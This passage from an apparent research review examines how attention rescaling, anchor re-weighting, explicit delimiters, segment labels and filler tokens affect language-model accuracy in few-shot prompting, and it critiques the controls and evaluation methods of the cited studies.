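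On text tasks, changing the prompt could improve accuracy far more than rescaling attention. Asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason step by step raised its accuracy on MathQA from 31.8 to 61.2 per cent, and ZeroTuning then added 1.3 points.

### Anchor re-weighting

Halving a sink's weight treats all content tokens alike. Wang and colleagues, who proposed that label words act as anchors, instead learn a separate factor for each label word in every head and layer:

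$$\hat{A}(q, p_i) = \exp(\beta_i)\, A(q, p_i)$$

Here *q* is the final position and *pᵢ* the position of the *i*-th label word. The method applies the factor after the softmax and does not renormalise. If the last colon gives attention weights of 0.6 to a sink, 0.3 to "Positive" and 0.1 to "Negative", doubling the weight on "Positive" gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, which sum to 1.3. The ratio between the two label words changes from 3:1 to 6:1. Unlike ACT and ZeroTuning, this method changes the relative weights of the tokens that carry content.

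The idea comes from an analogy with logistic regression, a standard method of classification. With *x* for the final position's query divided by √*d*, and *k* for a label word's key, the log ratio of the attention weights on labels *i* and *C* is

$$\log \frac{A(q, p_i)}{A(q, p_C)} = (k_{p_i} - k_{p_C}) \cdot x$$

This has the form of a logistic regression without an intercept, the constant that makes one class more likely regardless of the input. The learned β adds this intercept.

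Wang and colleagues tested the method only on GPT2-XL, a model from 2019. The prompt had one demonstration per class, and they trained the factors on four more labelled examples per class. For comparison, they added the same examples to the prompt as ordinary demonstrations, except on AGNews, where only three per class would fit. Accuracies are percentages averaged over five random seeds.

| Method | SST-2 | TREC | AGNews | EmoC | Average |
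|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per class | 61.28 | 57.56 | 73.32 | 15.44 | 51.90 |
| Five demonstrations per class | 64.75 | 60.40 | 52.52 | 9.80 | 46.87 |
| One demonstration, learned factors | 90.07 | 60.92 | 81.94 | 41.64 | 68.64 |

GPT2-XL has 1,200 heads, so for the two labels of SST-2, the method trains 2,400 factors on only eight examples. But training lasts only 80 updates, from ten passes over those examples. At the learning rate used, a factor that starts at 1 would usually end at no more than about 2.2.

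Accuracy rose by 16.7 points on average, but by 28.8 on SST-2 and only 3.4 on TREC, where the learned factors did just half a point better than extra demonstrations. One possible reason is that GPT2-XL is strongly biased towards one label on SST-2, which a constant factor can correct. On TREC, it confuses particular pairs of labels, such as "Description" and "Entity", and a constant factor that shifts predictions towards one of them will fix some errors and cause others.

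Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains confirm the importance of anchors, but they did not include the control needed to support this. They would need to train the same number of factors on other tokens, such as colons or random words in the demonstrations, and find smaller gains.

### Whether the gains survive on separate data

A method that tries hundreds of heads and several factors will find some settings that look good by chance, so the final test needs questions that weren't used to choose the settings. Wang and colleagues did this for anchor re-weighting by training the factors on examples from the training sets and testing on 1,000 questions from the test sets.

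It is less clear whether the other two methods were tested on different questions from those used for selection or tuning. Yu and colleagues call their selection sample held out and say it makes up less than a tenth of the validation data. That can't be true of every dataset, because the CB scores move in steps of 1.79 points, which implies 56 questions in total. They also don't say whether the final scores exclude the questions used to select heads. Han and colleagues don't describe how they separated their 500 tuning examples from the test questions. Most of their scores move in steps of 0.2 points, as they would with 500 test questions, so the gain on MMLU from 67.4 to 68.8 per cent is seven questions. The gain on SST-2 is 92 questions, far too many to be chance.

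Two further results suggest that ZeroTuning's larger gains are not just overfitting to labels. Han and colleagues tested a variant that chooses the settings without labels, by minimising the average entropy of the model's next-word predictions, which is low when a few words have most of the probability. This variant averaged 67.0 per cent on five tasks, compared with 67.5 for the labelled version and 59.0 for the unmodified model. They ran the search on the test questions, so the result shows that labels are unnecessary but not that the settings work on new questions. They also kept the original settings and inserted 300 irrelevant tokens after the first token. The unmodified model's accuracy on SST-2 fell to 32.0 per cent, while ZeroTuning still reached 85.4.

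Tests by other teams are less favourable. When Han and colleagues ran ACT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it averaged 60.1 per cent over the classification tasks, hardly above the baseline of 59.7. It gained 11.8 points on SST-2 but lost 11.0 on BoolQ. They calibrated it with 500 examples, half the number that Yu and colleagues recommend, which may have hurt its results. These results and ZeroTuning's losses in Zhu and colleagues' experiments are a reason to expect smaller gains on a new model than the original papers report.

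### Whether simple output calibration would do as well

Output calibration adds a constant to the score of each label without changing the inside of the model. Suppose a model's score for "Positive" minus its score for "Negative" is about −0.5 for favourable reviews and −2.5 for unfavourable ones. The model answers "Negative" every time, although its scores separate the two kinds of review. Adding 1.5 to the score for "Positive" fixes this, and a few labelled examples are enough to estimate that number. Wang and colleagues cite 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues on calibrating few-shot predictions in this general way.

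None of the three main papers includes such a baseline. The omission matters most for anchor re-weighting, because its derivation consists of adding an intercept for each label. Han and colleagues did compare ZeroTuning with changing the temperature, but this is too weak a baseline because it divides all the output scores by the same number and so can't change which label ranks first. They also made a stronger comparison, with LoRA fine-tuning. With the same 500 examples from BoolQ, LoRA reached 81.2 per cent, ZeroTuning 82.4 and the two together 83.6. If the test had 500 questions, LoRA and ZeroTuning were only six questions apart.

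A few of Han and colleagues' examples suggest that ZeroTuning does more than add a constant to the label scores. Raising the first token's weight correctly changed one film review's label from "negative" to "positive" and another's from "positive" to "negative". Adding a constant could produce only one of these changes. Researchers could test this on a whole dataset by computing the AUC-ROC of the label scores before and after the intervention. In a two-label task, adding a constant doesn't change the AUC-ROC, so any increase would mean the model had become better at telling the classes apart.

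### Whether rescaling reduces format spread

Han and colleagues come closest to testing whether rescaling reduces sensitivity to prompt format. They compared three prompts for Llama-3.1-8B: one complete, one without the opening instruction, and one with a modified instruction about the answer. With ZeroTuning, the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 5.6 points to 4.6 on MMLU and from 2.6 to 1.2 on SST-2. If each test had 500 questions, these reductions amount to five and seven questions. The prompts also differed in their instructions, so the gaps don't measure format spread, which is the variation in accuracy across formats with the same content. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report accuracy across such formats.

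No method here has therefore been shown to reduce format spread. Researchers could test this with Su and colleagues' 30 delimiters by choosing the heads and scaling factors with newlines between the demonstrations, keeping them fixed for the other 29 characters, and checking whether the standard deviation of the scores falls. Output calibration, also fitted only on the newline version, would be the baseline. ACT may do worse than ZeroTuning, because nearly half of the sinks that Yu and colleagues counted were full stops and newlines. Replacing the newlines would change which tokens ACT reduces attention to, in heads selected for the old format, while the first token, which ZeroTuning rescales, would stay the same.

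## Marking boundaries explicitly in prompts and training

If a poor delimiter lowers accuracy because the model misses the boundaries between examples, marking those boundaries explicitly should help, especially with characters rarely used as separators, and should bring the scores for different delimiters closer together. But a boundary marker is also an extra token, and extra tokens may help because they give the model more computation before it answers.

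### Naming the delimiter

Before the examples, Su and colleagues added a line describing them as questions with answers, "separated by" the character in use. They repeated their tests with all 30 characters on three of their models, leaving out Gemma-2-9B because it has no system prompt. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation across characters in percentage points, without and with the line.

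| Test | Model | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8 → 42.7 | 3.7 → 4.1 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 → 63.9 | 5.7 → 3.8 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7 → 76.5 | 4.1 → 3.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 → 57.8 | 6.7 → 10.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7 → 83.1 | 1.0 → 0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 52.2 → 77.8 | 9.8 → 4.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 → 49.2 | 1.2 → 1.7 |
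| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 51.5 | 0.4 → 1.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-70B | 68.7 → 70.2 | 0.6 → 0.4 |

Su and colleagues swapped the "Yes" and "No" labels of the two MMLU rows in their table of averages, so the table makes it look as if naming the delimiter lowers accuracy. Their separate summary of the original prompts confirms that the lower figures belong to the prompts without the line naming the delimiter.

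Naming the delimiter in the prompt raised the average in all nine cases. Su and colleagues conclude that it makes models more robust, but the standard deviation fell in only five cases and rose in all three tests of Llama-3.1-8B. On CommonsenseQA, that model scored 24.8 per cent with "%" and 24.2 with an underscore when the prompt didn't name the delimiter. When the prompt named it, the scores were 74.4 and 28.0, so the gap grew from 0.6 points to 46.4.

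The MMLU results for Qwen2.5-7B fit the boundary explanation better. Naming the delimiter raised accuracy by 20 points or more for "#", "$" and "}", which had scored badly, but by only 5.5 points for the newline, a conventional boundary. In the two Llama models, naming the newline changed MMLU accuracy by −2.0 and +0.4 points.

The large gains on CommonsenseQA are harder to interpret. The MMLU prompts already described the questions, and the researchers replaced that description with one that also named the delimiter. On the other two tests, including CommonsenseQA, they added a description where there had been none. The gain may therefore come from telling the model that it is looking at questions with answers. Naming the newline on CommonsenseQA raised Llama-3.1-8B from 50.9 to 72.7 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B from 59.8 to 76.3, which supports this explanation. Su and colleagues didn't test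 the same description without the words about the delimiter, or a description naming a character that the prompt doesn't use, as a control.

### Fine-tuning on varied delimiters

A model might also learn to handle any delimiter if it is trained on many of them. Su and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on instruction data, with varying characters in place of the fixed newline in the chat template (the wording that surrounds each message). They compared the result with the same training on an unchanged template.

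Training with varied delimiters lowered average accuracy from 57.4 to 55.3 per cent on MMLU and from 73.9 to 72.8 on CommonsenseQA, but raised it from 44.4 to 47.2 on ARC-Challenge. The researchers suspect that the training did not consistently help because the data contained no few-shot examples. Unusual characters appeared in the chat template, but the model never had to use one to separate demonstrations.

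After ordinary fine-tuning, there was also very little sensitivity left to remove, since the gap between the best and worst characters was at most 2.2 points on each test. The experiment therefore can't show whether varied delimiters would help a model that is still sensitive to them. A better test would put the varied characters between demonstrations and start from one of the models with a large gap.

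### A marker after every sentence

Liu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Think in Sentences*, mark much smaller units. They use a separate program to split text into sentences and insert a delimiter, usually `<seg>`, after each one. In the prompting version, the demonstrations and the question contain these delimiters, and the model continues the pattern in its answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with the delimiters. DROP tests reading comprehension.

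| Test | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.4 → 70.0 | 62.9 → 67.3 | 86.6 → 86.4 | 74.0 → 74.8 |
| GSM8K | 73.9 → 81.7 | 75.5 → 78.0 | 90.1 → 92.0 | 95.0 → 95.3 |
| MATH | 53.3 → 54.3 | 32.6 → 32.3 | 73.0 → 75.8 | 89.4 → 90.6 |
| DROP | 38.1 → 50.6 | 46.4 → 53.2 | 58.7 → 60.4 | 75.1 → 79.1 |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 16 cases, and the gains were mostly larger in the smaller models. Liu and colleagues believe that the delimiter prompts the model to review one sentence and plan the next, so it should mainly help when the model writes out its reasoning. On MMLU, adding delimiters raised their fine-tuned model's score by 1.1 points when it wrote out its reasoning and lowered it by 0.7 when it didn't. But three of the four models gained most on DROP, the only test in the table where they answered without written reasoning. The delimiters may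 help there by separating the facts in the passage. They may also help the model end its answer in the right place, which matters because the scoring required an exact match.

In the training version, the delimiter is a new token. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3-8B on instruction data that had this token after every sentence, so the model learned to both read and produce it. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with a version that used ten meaningless "pause" tokens.

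| Fine-tuning | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | DROP | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0 | 72.5 | 30.9 | 48.5 | 34.3 | 26.9 | 56.7 |
| Pause tokens | 56.1 | 75.4 | 33.5 | 56.0 | 35.7 | 24.2 | – |
| Sentence delimiters | 60.1 | 74.9 | 31.6 | 54.3 | 40.7 | 27.4 | 62.8 |

Sentence delimiters beat ordinary fine-tuning on all seven tests, although the gain on HumanEval was only ten of its 164 programming problems. Pause tokens did better still on GSM8K, MATH and DROP, so extra tokens unrelated to sentence boundaries were enough to produce the whole gain on those tests. Sentence delimiters had the advantage on the knowledge tests, where pause tokens lowered accuracy on MMLU and GPQA.

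The fine-tuned model also came to depend on the delimiters. Without them in the input, its accuracy fell to 71.4 per cent on GSM8K, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning, and to 50.9 on DROP.

On GSM8K, the new delimiter drew much more attention from the last token of each sentence than full stops and newlines did. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the delimiter works as an anchor. But an attention sink would produce the same result, and they didn't measure value vectors or patch the delimiter's state. They acknowledge that a causal analysis is still needed.

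### Labelled segments in a long text

An explicit boundary can also let a model refer to a specific part of the text. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) divides a long text into numbered segments of about 2,000 tokens. As the model writes its reasoning, it uses tags to state whether it needs the whole text, particular segments or only its own notes. The software then hides any other segments until the model changes its request.

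The researchers expected models to recognise the boundaries between chat messages more reliably than new delimiters, because models are trained on so many chats. So they presented each segment as the result of a separate tool call and compared this format with four others. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on 15 long-text tasks.

| Segment format | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen-3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
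| No segments, ordinary attention | 86.5 | 84.9 |
| Tool-call results | 85.1 | 82.8 |
| Alternating assistant and user messages | 86.0 | 79.8 |
| Separate user messages | 86.5 | 80.6 |
| XML tags in one message | 85.9 | 81.4 |
| Markdown headings in one message | 83.9 | 79.1 |
| Tool-call results, equal-length cuts | 85.5 | 81.1 |

The choice of format changed accuracy by up to 2.6 points in Gemma and 3.7 in Qwen. These gaps are small compared with the effects of single characters in older models, but comparing five sensible formats is a much milder test than comparing 30 arbitrary characters. Most of the figures come from single runs, where differences of about 1 point can arise by chance.

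The results give little support to the preference for message boundaries. Tool-call results did best in Qwen, but XML tags within one message beat the other two formats that used separate messages. In Gemma, XML tags also scored slightly higher than tool-call results.

The last row shows what happens when the cuts ignore the structure of the text. Ho and colleagues normally cut at paragraph breaks where possible. When they instead split the text into the same number of equal-length segments at arbitrary points, accuracy rose by 0.4 points for Gemma and fell by 1.7 for Qwen. With segments this long, a cut in the middle of a sentence disrupts only a small part of the content. The cuts help mainly by giving the model a label it can use, rather than by showing it where a natural unit ends.

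### Extra tokens as extra computation

*Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) explains why a meaningless token could help. A model that has read *K* tokens computes *K* vectors in each layer before it predicts the next token. If *M* dummy tokens follow the question, the model can compute *K* + *M* vectors in each layer before it answers. The added positions can attend to the question in different ways and pass on the results.

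"Think before you speak" trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, with a special pause token inserted at random positions to make up 10 per cent of each sequence. It then fine-tuned them with 10 or 50 pauses after each question. The larger model beat the same model trained without pauses on eight of nine tasks, with a gain of 18 points on SQuAD, which asks for answers from a passage. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 7.5 to 8.5 per cent. Adding pauses only in fine-tuning gave mixed results, and adding full stops to an ordinary model gave no gain, so the model evidently had to learn to use the extra positions.

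In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) show what such positions could compute. Their main task gives a model a list of numbers and asks whether any three add up to zero when each digit is added separately and only the last digit of each sum is kept. For 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because 10 + 73 + 27 gives 00. One dot after the list could attend to 10 and 73 and compute 83. In the next layer, it could find the 27 that completes the sum, while other dots check the other pairs at the same time.

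A transformer with 34 million parameters solved lists of 12 items perfectly with dots and reached 66 per cent accuracy without them, which is close to guessing. Training had to include both dots and written solutions that broke the problem into independent sums. Dots can't replace written reasoning when one step depends on the result of another, because the model doesn't feed a result from one dot back in as the next token.

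Pfau and colleagues noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from such filler tokens, but some larger models released since then do. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer, using models with no special training for this. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 54 to about 72 per cent on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and from 31 to 61 per cent on systems of equations. Kimi K2's score on the equations rose from 18 to 36 per cent. Qwen 3 480B, which is roughly similar in scale, gained little on one task and nothing on addition, so size alone doesn't explain the ability.

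Two of their findings suggest that the model uses the filler for computation. Filler before the question gave no gain, as expected with a causal mask. An experiment with 100 dots also showed that the dots had become anchors. The researchers copied the dots' stored keys and values from one question into another that had the same number to add but a different fact to recall. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the predictions for the second, and became the model's actual answer in 13 per cent of cases.

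### Controls that separate the two explanations

Extra computation can't explain why one delimiter works better than another in the 30-character tests, where nearly every character adds the same number of tokens. It also probably doesn't explain why naming the delimiter helps, because the line that names it comes before the questions. Both explanations are plausible mainly for sentence delimiters, which both mark boundaries and add tokens.

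| Control | Prediction if the boundary matters | Prediction if computation matters | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of delimiters at random positions | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Liu and colleagues |
| Same number of extra tokens in one block after the question | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Nobody; Liu and colleagues used a fixed ten |
| Several delimiters at each boundary | No further gain | Further gain, up to a limit | Nobody |
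| Delimiter states replaced with an average state | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Nobody; Brauer and colleagues copied states between questions, with filler tokens |

Delimiters placed at random improved Qwen2-7B slightly, and delimiters at the ends of sentences improved it much more. Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from marking the boundary. They also placed delimiters at fixed intervals. Intervals of 4 or 8 tokens made performance worse. The best intervals, 32 to 64 tokens, were close to the usual sentence length but worked less well than real sentence ends.

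However, the gap between random and sentence placement may exaggerate the role of boundaries, because a delimiter in the middle of a phrase also interrupts the text, which could cancel some of the benefit of extra computation. Brauer and colleagues found that scrambled numbers or letters helped DeepSeek V3 about 10 points less than ordered ones on the simplest addition task, so the form of the extra tokens matters even when none marks a sentence.

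Liu and colleagues also compared nine delimiters. Tags in angle brackets and "####" beat the original prompt on all three tests, while full stops, newlines and ordinary words were less reliable. They attribute the difference to the clearer signal. But a tag probably takes several tokens in a model without a special token for it, and a full stop only one, so the better delimiters may also have provided more computation.

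DeepSeek-V3 would be a good model for the missing test because it gained from both sentence delimiters and filler tokens. Researchers could give it the same DROP questions in three conditions: with one delimiter after each sentence, with three after each sentence, and with an equal number of dots after the question. They would need to match the number of tokens rather than characters, and use the same kind of markers in the demonstrations.
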